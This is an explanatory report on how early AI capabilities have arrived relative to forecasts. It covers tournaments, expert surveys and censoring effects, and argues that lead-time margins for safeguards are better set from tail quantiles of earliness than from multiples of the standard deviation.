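# Early and extreme errors in AI capability forecasts, and why margins based on standard deviations can leave too little lead time

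## What is an early arrival, and how is a lead-time margin calculated?

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of when an AI system will first be able to do a specific task, such as breaking into a defended computer network without human help. Developers and governments plan safeguards around these dates. For example, a company may want better protection against model theft before its models become dangerous if stolen, and a government may want synthetic DNA suppliers to screen orders before chatbots can coach a novice through making a virus. These safeguards take months or years to put in place, so developers and governments have to start work based on a forecast.

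An early arrival is a capability that appears before its forecast date. If the safeguard against it isn't ready yet, people face the danger without protection until it is. When a capability arrives late, the safeguard sits idle for a while and its owners have spent money sooner than they needed to. One early arrival was OpenAI's o3 model matching a group of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test by April 2025. Most participants in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* had not expected this until after 2030. Planners can allow for such errors by aiming to finish safeguards ahead of the forecast date. The lead-time margin is how far ahead they aim to finish, and its proper length depends on whether past errors lean towards early arrival and on how large the rare worst ones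 are.

There are other ways to prepare for an early arrival. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a broad range of timelines as plausible, including very capable general AI before the end of this decade. It therefore concentrates on mitigations that fit into current development, so that developers have something to put in place whenever they need it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a margin of safety in capability instead of time, such as a limit halfway to human expert level. The warning time from such a margin shrinks as progress speeds up, so a margin in time has to be calculated from dates. If systems would take two years to cover the remaining half, they would take only one if progress doubled in speed.

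### Arrival date, forecast horizon and earliness

A capability's arrival date is the day an AI system first meets a stated threshold. The threshold has to be exact enough for two people to agree on the day, such as "solves 90% of this fixed set of programming tasks" rather than "as good as a programmer."

A due date is a forecast of the same form. Suppose a midwife tells a couple on 20 January that their baby will come on 20 June. The forecast horizon, meaning the time between making a forecast and the date it names, is five months. The baby comes on 6 June. Earliness is the forecast date minus the actual one:

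E = F − A

where F is the forecast arrival date and A the actual one. Here E is 14 days. Had the baby come on 25 June, E would have been −5 days. Positive earliness always means that the thing came early.

Writers on forecasting disagree about the sign of an error, so it needs to be stated. The textbook chapter *Error measures* subtracts the actual value from the forecast, as above, but adds that many forecasters do the reverse and that anyone discussing errors should first agree on the definition. Davydenko and Goodwin (2021), in *Assessing point forecast bias across multiple time series*, subtract the forecast from the actual value and remark that a positive average then means, counterintuitively, that the forecasts were too low. A reader who combines numbers from both sources could easily count an early arrival as a late one.

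Earliness in years also does not show how large an error is relative to the forecast. One year early is a small error on a twenty-year forecast and a large one on a two-year forecast. The arrival ratio, which is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, is 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If the forecast wait is H years and the arrival ratio is r, the earliness in years is E = H(1 − r). An event forecast as still to come cannot arrive before the forecast is made, so r cannot fall below zero and E cannot exceed H. Late errors have no such limit. Ratios are useful for comparing errors from different horizons, but margins should be set using E because planners work to a calendar.

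### The margin as a quantile

The couple want the cot assembled ten days before the due date. The baby comes fourteen days early and spends four days without a cot. In general, a safeguard with a margin of M years is ready at the date F − M, and it is late when the capability arrives before then:

A < F − M

Moving the terms around gives F − A > M, which is to say

E > M

So the safeguard is late exactly when the earliness, E, exceeds the margin, M, and the unprotected period then lasts E − M. Whether the margin is enough depends only on the size of the forecast error, not on whether the forecast date was 2029 or 2040.

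This assumes that the builders know how long the safeguard takes to build. If that time is B, they must start at F − M − B. In practice B is uncertain too, but treating it as known leaves the arrival date as the only unknown and separates the effect of forecast errors from that of construction delays.

Nobody knows E in advance, so the planner has to think in probabilities. The shortfall probability is the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready, P(E > M). Suppose the planner will accept a shortfall probability of α, say 5%. Then M must satisfy

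P(E ≤ M) = 1 − α

The value that solves this equation is the (1 − α) quantile of E, meaning the cut-off with a share 1 − α of the distribution at or below it. The median, for example, is the 50% quantile. A planner who accepts a 5% risk needs the 95% quantile of earliness, and one who accepts 1% needs the 99% quantile. This is the smallest M that keeps the risk within the planner's limit. The rule needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

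Traffic planners use the same rule. *Travel Time Reliability*, a brochure from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives the example of a trip that takes 20 minutes on average. A traveller who adds a buffer of 40%, or 8 minutes, allows 28 minutes and arrives on time 95% of the time. The buffer is the gap between the average and the 95% quantile of travel time. FHWA prefers percentiles to the standard deviation because the standard deviation is hard to explain to the public and gives early and late arrivals equal weight, although travellers mind lateness far more. Safeguard planners have the opposite preference, because a capability that arrives early does harm, while a late one costs only money.

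If several hundred past errors from comparable forecasts were available, we could find the margin by sorting them and taking the value that 5% exceed. With only twenty errors, the 5% margin depends on the one or two largest, and the 1% margin lies somewhere beyond all of them. Values that errors exceed only 5% or 1% of the time are called tail quantiles. Because so few errors are that large, it is appealing to use a shortcut that estimates tail quantiles from the whole set of errors, including the many ordinary ones near the middle.

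### The shortcut: a multiple of the standard deviation

The standard deviation, σ, measures the spread of a set of errors. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones. *Error measures* illustrates this with ten forecasts that are each off by exactly one unit. Changing one outcome so that its forecast misses by nine raises the average absolute error from 1 to 1.8 and the average squared error from 1 to 9.

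To get from σ to a tail quantile, one has to know the shape of the distribution, and the customary choice is the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve with density

f(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

where μ is the mean. In this distribution the mean and the median coincide, about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of μ, and the frequency of larger deviations falls off very fast. Two numbers, μ and σ, fix every quantile. The share of values above M depends only on how many standard deviations M lies above the mean, a number that statisticians write as z. Setting z = (M − μ)/σ and solving for M gives

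M = μ + zσ

If past errors centre on zero, μ = 0 and the formula becomes M = zσ. For a shortfall probability of 5%, z is 1.645, and for 1% it is 2.326. Retailers often use the same formula to decide how much spare stock to hold against a surge in demand. A margin calculated this way is a symmetric margin, because early and late errors contribute equally to σ.

The running example in this report is invented, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. A forecaster expects a certain capability five years from today. The forecaster's past errors, all from five-year forecasts, centre on zero and have a standard deviation of 1.5 years. These figures give the following normal margins.

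| Accepted shortfall probability | z | Margin (zσ) | Safeguard ready, in years from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.282 | 1.9 years | 3.1 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 2.5 years | 2.5 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 3.5 years | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 4.6 years | 0.4 |

Lowering the risk from 5% to 1% takes one year from the planner's preparation time. Lowering it from 5% to 0.1% cuts the risk fifty-fold but less than doubles the margin. The margin grows this slowly only because a normal curve has such thin tails, so the bottom rows of the table depend most heavily on the assumed shape. The normal curve also gives some probability to arrivals more than five years early, which is impossible for an event forecast to happen in five years, but with σ at 1.5 years that probability is only about 0.04%.

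*Normal Distribution*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual justification for the bell curve, which is that the average of a large sample is approximately normal whatever the distribution of the individual values. This result is about averages, so it does not directly apply to a planner's single error in forecasting one capability. NIST advises testing for normality before using methods that assume it.

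We also can't tell from one outcome whether the margin was right. A correct 5% margin fails one time in twenty on average, so a safeguard can come too late even if its margin was sound. Luck can also make a safeguard ready in time despite a poor margin. *Error measures* makes the same point about forecast intervals, which we can judge only over many forecasts made with the same method.

### Bias, skewness and heavy tails

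The shortcut M = zσ can fail in three distinct ways, which call for different repairs.

Forecasts are biased when the median earliness is not zero. The standard deviation does not measure this bias. If every capability arrived exactly half a year early, all the errors would be equal, so σ would be zero, the formula would give a margin of zero, and the safeguard would be late every time. A planner who knows the size of the bias can easily correct for it by shifting the whole margin by that amount and leaving the spread unchanged.

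Many papers, including *Error measures*, define bias by the mean error instead. The choice makes no difference when errors are symmetrical, but it can reverse the conclusion about bias when they are lopsided. In a preprint, Davydenko and Goodwin construct an artificial series with a long upper tail, in which the median outcome is about 148 and the mean about 168. A forecaster who always says 148 will be too high as often as too low, but the average outcome will exceed the forecast by about 20. If these numbers were waiting times in weeks, the mean error would indicate late arrival even though half the events came early. Davydenko and Goodwin regard the median as the more relevant test when errors are lopsided, and it suits a planner who wants to know whether early arrival is more common than late arrival.

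Skewness is a longer tail of errors on one side of the centre than on the other. The usual measure takes each error's distance from the mean in standard deviations, cubes it and averages the cubes, so that long early errors push the result above zero and long late ones push it below. Errors can be skewed without being biased. For example, half may be early and half late, with the early ones running to three years and the late ones stopping at one. A single σ combines the two sides, so the margin is too short if the long tail is on the early side and longer than necessary if it is on the late side, at least for the small risks that planners usually care about. Shifting the centre does not correct this, because the planner needs the spread of the early errors alone.

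A distribution has heavy tails when very large errors are more frequent than in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. A quantile plot shows this by setting the sorted errors against the values that a normal distribution would give. Normal errors fall along a straight line, and heavy tails bend away from it at the ends. The common measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It equals 3 for a normal distribution, and many authors subtract the 3 and report "excess" kurtosis, which *Distribution shape measures*, another textbook chapter, describes as the weight of the tails compared with the normal. Heavy tails can occur in a symmetrical distribution. *How skewness and kurtosis affect your distribution*, a help page from the statistical software company Minitab, shows two symmetrical histograms, only one of which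 is normal. When the tails are heavy but symmetrical, the centre is right and both sides have the same spread, but the multiplier z is wrong, and it is more wrong the smaller the risk the planner wants to reach.

People confuse bias, skewness and heavy tails partly because one bad miss can produce the symptoms of all three. For example, nine invented errors of −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 years, where positive means early, have a mean, median and skewness of zero and a kurtosis of 1.8. If the last capability arrives 4.5 years early instead of 2, the mean error rises to 0.28 years, which looks like bias. Skewness rises to 1.0 and kurtosis to 3.5, just above the normal distribution's value of 3. The standard deviation grows from 1.3 to 1.8 years, so the symmetric margin lengthens by about two fifths at every level of risk. Only the median stays at zero. Nine errors are too few to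 show whether the last miss comes from a long early tail, heavy tails on both sides, or an ordinary distribution with one unlucky draw.

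## Have AI capabilities arrived earlier than forecasters expected?

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how well AI systems would score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. They overestimated some other outcomes, such as how much chatbots would help novices in a laboratory. The evidence comes from a handful of tournaments and surveys, nearly all since 2016, that together cover somewhat more than a hundred AI outcomes.

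Most of these forecasts predict a score instead of a date. A typical question is what the best AI system will score on a certain test at the end of next year, so the error is measured in percentage points. A planner needs to know how many months early the capability came, which can't be worked out from the points alone. Suppose the best system scores 40% in January and forecasters expect 60% by the end of December, but the score then is 80%, an error of 20 points. If scores rose steadily, they passed 60% in the middle of the year, six months early. If they stayed at 40% until a new model came out on 24 December, the capability came only one week early.

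### Errors in scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 produced some of the lowest forecasts. Its 169 participants spent four months forecasting risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and trying to persuade one another. They included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

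By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Some were about the best AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Forecasters in a 2021 contest had also predicted MATH scores that were too low. Participants also forecast when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to these outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

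| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 25% probability happen one time in four, so one such event doesn't show that a forecast was wrong. But progress was faster than the experts expected in all four cases, which suggests that their forecasts were biased toward slow progress. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening. However, the same improvements in language models raised all four results, so the tournament is better evidence of one large surprise than of four separate ones.

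The participants were too optimistic about two other technologies, so general caution about new technology does not explain their low AI forecasts. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove more than thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

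Individual participants also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which are easy to predict this way. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not show an advantage over the algorithm.

An earlier tournament gave a more even result. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question he found the percentile of the pooled forecast at which the true value fell. If forecasters don't systematically guess too high or too low and they state their uncertainty correctly, true values fall at every percentile equally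 often. Prieto could not detect any departure from that pattern across all the questions he scored.

Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. Benchmark scores rose faster than the pooled forecasts, while computing power and the number of new AI papers grew more slowly. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

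Prieto doubts that all of these quantities measure AI progress. Some of the computing questions used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, and most of those machines run scientific simulations instead of training AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. For a planner worried about dangerous capabilities, the benchmark questions are therefore more informative than the overall average.

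Progress also fell far short of some Metaculus forecasts. When the true value was below the pooled forecast's median, it was also below the 10th percentile more than half the time. If the percentiles had been accurate, this would have happened only one time in five.

Forecasters who expect fast progress have come closer on benchmarks. For a survey about the year 2025, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The research organisation Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table shows the errors as time, assuming that each score rose steadily through the year.

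| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Approximate timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 3 weeks early |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9 months late |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 months early |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months early |
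| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 2 weeks early |

The median of these five errors is three weeks early. Their mean is almost exactly zero because the one late error is about as long as the four early ones combined. That late error, nine months for SWE-bench, is also the least certain figure in the table. The score had not reached 88% by the end of the year, so the nine months come from extending the line into 2026. Some respondents had also seen an older starting score of 55%, and a line drawn from there gives a delay of only three months.

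One cause of the large miss on Cybench, a hacking test, was that many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, since these would bring closer scrutiny. Their forecasts therefore depended on what companies would disclose as well as what the models could do, and planners may meet this problem again.

The AI Digest results suggest that the tendency of AI capabilities to arrive earlier than forecast depends on whose forecasts the planner uses. The comparison with the Persuasion Tournament is rough, because the AI Digest respondents forecast only one year ahead and had already seen the progress of 2023 and 2024. Among these respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

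Experts on another panel have since underestimated AI progress too. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters who answer new questions every month. In late 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was at least four years earlier than the median expert expected.

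This result is based on only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment below the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. Each solved problem adds almost seven points to the score, so the median expert's error for 2026 was about three problems. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and later sets may be harder.

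In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI models' 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

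The best model had therefore reached the public's figure almost eight months early, but its horizon was still 18 minutes short of the experts' figure. The median expert expected a horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. After the May result, the best model's horizon had to double less than one and a half more times to reach 8 hours.

### Errors in dates

A lead-time margin depends on errors in dates, and there are far fewer of these. The Olympiad forecasts were about dates. Both groups gave less than a 10% chance of gold by July 2025, so their median dates must have been later.

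For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median respondent expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a virology test only after 2030. The o3 model reached that level in April 2025, at least five years and eight months earlier than the median forecast.

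Few margins would have covered that error. A government that expected the capability at the start of 2031 and planned to have its safeguard ready five years earlier would have had it in January 2026, nine months too late. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached that level.

However, 68 people's forecasts of one threshold can be checked against only one outcome, no matter how closely they agree. The institute thinks AI systems have probably met another of the study's thresholds too, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats. Most experts had expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The two that may already have arrived both concern written answers.

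In 2016 Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each one, they estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 milestones by then and judged that 10 (plausibly 7 to 15) had happened.

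Levermore also tested whether earlier or later dates would have been more accurate. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their predicted waits by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, and dividing them by 1.2 worsened it to 0.24. Using a factor of 1.5 gave even worse scores in both directions.

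Changing every wait by the same factor means assuming that the typical arrival ratio is not one. Levermore's result is therefore evidence against a large overall bias in the 2016 forecasts. It cannot rule out a small one, because he rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the researchers had stated, and some of his judgements about what had happened were subjective. The average also combined faster progress than expected in writing and coding with slower progress than expected in games and robotics.

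In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared when each milestone was reached with the year by which researchers had given it an even chance. He counted six milestones that came early and six that came late. A strict reading of the dates in his table gives eight late milestones, of which three were reached six to twelve months late and five were still overdue. The six early milestones came four or five years before their forecast date, a larger error than for the three reached late. The forecast date for all six was 2026, which suggests that many researchers had answered "ten years".

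Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly different researchers, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the median date and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Three of these, including poker at championship level, had already happened before the survey began. The researchers' answers on those three show that they did not know their field's recent results. They are not arrival errors, because no forecast can give warning of something that has already happened.

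ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey ended, and judges ruled that it met five more milestones, including answering simple factual questions better than an expert. The researchers' median forecasts for these five were 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years, so the milestones arrived between a little under 4 and almost 10 years early. Each was early by nearly the whole forecast wait, which is the most a milestone can be early.

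These five errors are not independent, because ChatGPT caused all of them. Alexander also could not have found a milestone in the 2022 survey that arrived later than forecast, because the earliest median date was 2024, which had not yet passed. Enough of the dates in the 2016 survey had passed to show errors in both directions, so its even result is better evidence about bias. The ChatGPT milestones are more useful for judging how large an early error can be.

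Alexander suggests that researchers name a number of years that sounds reasonable for a task's difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half the time that had passed. If researchers forecast by habit in this way, their forecasts can look accurate at one time and far too late a few years afterwards, even if they are just as careful.

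The researchers who founded the field made the opposite error and expected capabilities too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match, about thirty years later than Simon predicted, which gives an arrival ratio of 4. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain was between about 13 and 30 years away. In 1962 he expected machines to take over the hardest problems of science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his forecast for a machine that surpasses all human thinking to around 1994.

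Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original texts and concluded that writers often exaggerate this early optimism. For example, a magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying so. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about a quarter expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

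Early researchers who expected human-level machines by 1992 were wrong by decades. Their errors should probably count for little when a planner sets a margin today, because they had no long series of test results to extend and rarely named an exact threshold. But their forecasts do show that people close to AI research can have a strong tendency to overestimate progress, so we cannot assume that the recent tendency to underestimate it will last.

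Some of the longest-range modern forecasts are censored, meaning that the event has not yet happened and the error is only partly known. In the Persuasion Tournament, participants also forecast when an AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person, and meet three other conditions. Hadshar gives median dates of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI specialists, though only nine AI specialists answered. Neither date has passed, and the system could still arrive decades early.

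### Forecasts about AI outside benchmarks

Benchmarks measure what a model does under test conditions, but safeguards often concern what people can do with it, which forecasters have sometimes greatly overestimated. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether chatbots help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. It gave 153 participants eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models, some without their usual biological safeguards.

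While the trial was under way, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many participants would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group of participants | Superforecasters | Virologists | All forecasters | Actual |
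|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 8% | 30% | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 16% | 40% | 27% | 5.2% |

The actual rates correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rate of 27% would have meant about twenty successes in the AI group. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it showed that the median forecast was much too high.

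After seeing the results, most forecasters lowered their expectations for later trials. Their new median forecasts for novices with AI were 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If these are right, the 27% they had originally expected in 2025 will not come before 2030. That late error would be about as large as the early error on the virology test. The revised forecasts have not yet been scored, and new models could overturn them.

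Forecasts about the virology test and the laboratory trial erred in opposite directions, although both concern AI and viruses. The test measured a model's written answers, while the trial measured whether beginners could turn a model's answers into working experiments. A planner who watches only the test would conclude that experts expect danger too late, and one who watches only the trial would conclude that they expect it too early. The two studies had different forecasters, which may also explain part of the contrast.

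However, results outside benchmarks do not always come late. The AI Digest respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI puts the figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it passed $16 billion after about seven months, five months earlier than respondents expected. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have made their forecasts too low even with a current figure.

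The same people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. If the three events were independent, the forecasts implied about a 12% chance that all would happen, so the result is only weak evidence that the respondents tend to underestimate AI progress. The ratings also depend on the company's judgement. The respondents overestimated public concern about technology, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

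### The record by kind of target

| Kind of target | Scored evidence | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, forecast by experts and general forecasters | Persuasion Tournament, Metaculus and LEAP | Mostly early |
| Benchmark scores, forecast by people who expect fast progress | Five AI Digest benchmarks | Close to zero, from 9 months late to 5 months early |
| Exact test thresholds with a forecast date | Olympiad gold and the virology test | Early, by more than five years for the virology test |
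| Writing and coding milestones | Surveys of 2016 and 2022 | Mostly early, with many of them due to ChatGPT |
| Games and robotics milestones | Survey of 2016, scored in 2023 | Mostly late |
| Computing power and number of papers | Metaculus | Late |
| Company revenue and risk ratings | Four AI Digest questions | Early, but only over one year |
| Novices' success in a laboratory | One trial with models from mid-2025 | Late |
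| Human-level AI, forecast before 1975 | A few well-known predictions and one survey | Late, by decades |

The evidence that AI capabilities arrive earlier than forecast is strongest for written and coding tests since about 2022, in forecasts by people who did not already expect very fast progress. A planner whose threshold is a score on such a test has reason to add lead time to allow for this bias. There is no similar reason to add time for physical tasks or for what novices can do with AI's help, because the few scored forecasts in those areas predicted faster progress than occurred. Even for written tests, the size of the correction is uncertain, because most of the cases in which capabilities arrived ahead of forecasts come from a few years when language models improved quickly.

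## Does the early lean come from which forecasts have been scored?

Part of the early lean does come from which forecasts have been scored. We can score a forecast as soon as its capability arrives, so early arrivals enter the record before the forecast date, while late arrivals enter it only afterward, which can take decades. A recent set of date forecasts therefore contains many early errors and few late ones, even if the forecasters made no systematic mistake. For censored forecasts, whose events haven't happened yet, we know only that the wait is longer than the time elapsed so far.

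### How accurate forecasts can look biased

Suppose forecasters consider 100 different capabilities and give each an even chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose also that they are exactly right, and that a capability which hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving in every year. The waits then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of capabilities that have arrived after t years is

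P(T ≤ t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 capabilities a median arrival date ten years away, with a constant chance of arrival at any time until then and after. After four years, the expected share that has arrived is 1 − 2^(−0.4), or 24%. All 24 would have come at least six years before their median date, and half would have come more than eight years before it. An analyst who scored only these 24 would conclude that the forecasters were badly biased.

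| Years since the forecasts | Capabilities that have arrived | Share of those that came early | Median earliness of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 100% | 8.1 years |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 5.8 years |
| 20 | 75% | 67% | 3.2 years |
| 40 | 94% | 53% | 0.9 years |

The true median earliness is zero. After twenty years, twice the forecast wait, two thirds of the scored errors are still early.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found the same effect in a simulation of yes-or-no forecasts. He generated 100,000 random events and gave an imaginary forecaster the exact probability that each would happen by its deadline. When he scored only the events whose outcome was already clear, those events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. The difference disappeared once every deadline had passed.

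He then looked for the effect on Metaculus, using 2,018 questions on all subjects that had answers by August 2024. Only 35 of them, or 1.7%, had deadlines after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent relative to the forecasts. The shift can be much larger in a collection of AI date questions, where most of the forecast dates are far in the future.

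### Dillon's count of the unresolved questions

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, ran into this problem in 2021 when he collected all 259 AI questions on Metaculus, 41 of which asked for a date. For each of the 41, he took the pooled forecast from a quarter of the way through the question's life, to avoid forecasts made when the answer was already obvious. Seven of the 41 events had happened, six of them before the forecast's median date and five of those six before its 25th percentile.

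Dillon suspected that the seven were an unrepresentative sample, so he also checked how many of the 41 events the forecasters had expected to happen by then. He had only the quartiles of each forecast, so the expected number in each row is a range.

| Forecast chance of happening by then | Questions | Expected to happen | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
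| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The seven events are close to the bottom of the range of about 6 to 16. Among the eleven questions with at least a 25% chance, the forecasters expected six to nine events and got four. Counting the unresolved questions reverses the first impression, because if the forecasters leaned either way, they expected progress too soon. The evidence for this is weak, partly because comments under one of the unresolved questions suggested that its event had happened.

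Some questions also stay open through neglect. A person who wrote many of the site's AI questions told Dillon that he would soon resolve up to 40 overdue ones, but eighteen months later he had not.

Dillon also scored 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. The median forecasts implied about 17 developments, but only 11 happened. If the questions were independent, a count this low would occur 2.5% of the time. Censoring cannot explain the shortfall, because it adds early "yes" answers and so raises the count. But all the questions ran for less than a year, and half ran for 77 days or less, so they are poor evidence about forecasts five or ten years ahead. A few developments also failed to count for reasons unrelated to difficulty. For example, nobody seemed to have attempted one task, and another question required a journal submission that nobody had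 made.

Another 16 questions had numerical answers indicating faster or slower progress, or more or less safety. Eight results landed on the faster or less safe side of the forecast, and eight on the slower or safer side. But 14 of the 16 fell outside the middle 50% of the forecast, where only half should have fallen. If the ranges were accurate and the questions independent, at least that many misses would occur about 0.2% of the time. The two results inside the range were both counts of papers published on a topic in one year. The forecasters showed no lean in either direction on these questions, but their ranges were far too narrow.

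Staff at Metaculus later reviewed 64 yes-or-no AI questions and found a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. They calculated that perfectly accurate probabilities would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so they could not rule out that the forecasts were accurate. They also reported that too few new questions had resolved to retest Dillon's conclusions.

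### Language models that date advances too late

A much larger recent study appears to show a strong early lean. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test set called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six language models to predict the month in which advances would become public. The main comparison used only advances that became public after each model's training data ended. All six models typically predicted dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

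The 2,755 date questions all come from published results, so they leave out advances that researchers hoped for but have not achieved. The exponential example has the same selection effect. One question was about when researchers would find a certain way to strengthen opioid painkillers in mice without adding to their side effects. GPT-5.4 answered November 2029, but the result came out in December 2025. 2029 could still have been a reasonable median for a result that might have taken ten years or never come at all.

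The time limits also make late answers almost unavoidable. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025 and the last advances date from March 2026, so a predicted date between those months can be at most about seven months too early, but predictions can be any number of years too late. For five of the six models, the average predicted date was later than every advance in the set.

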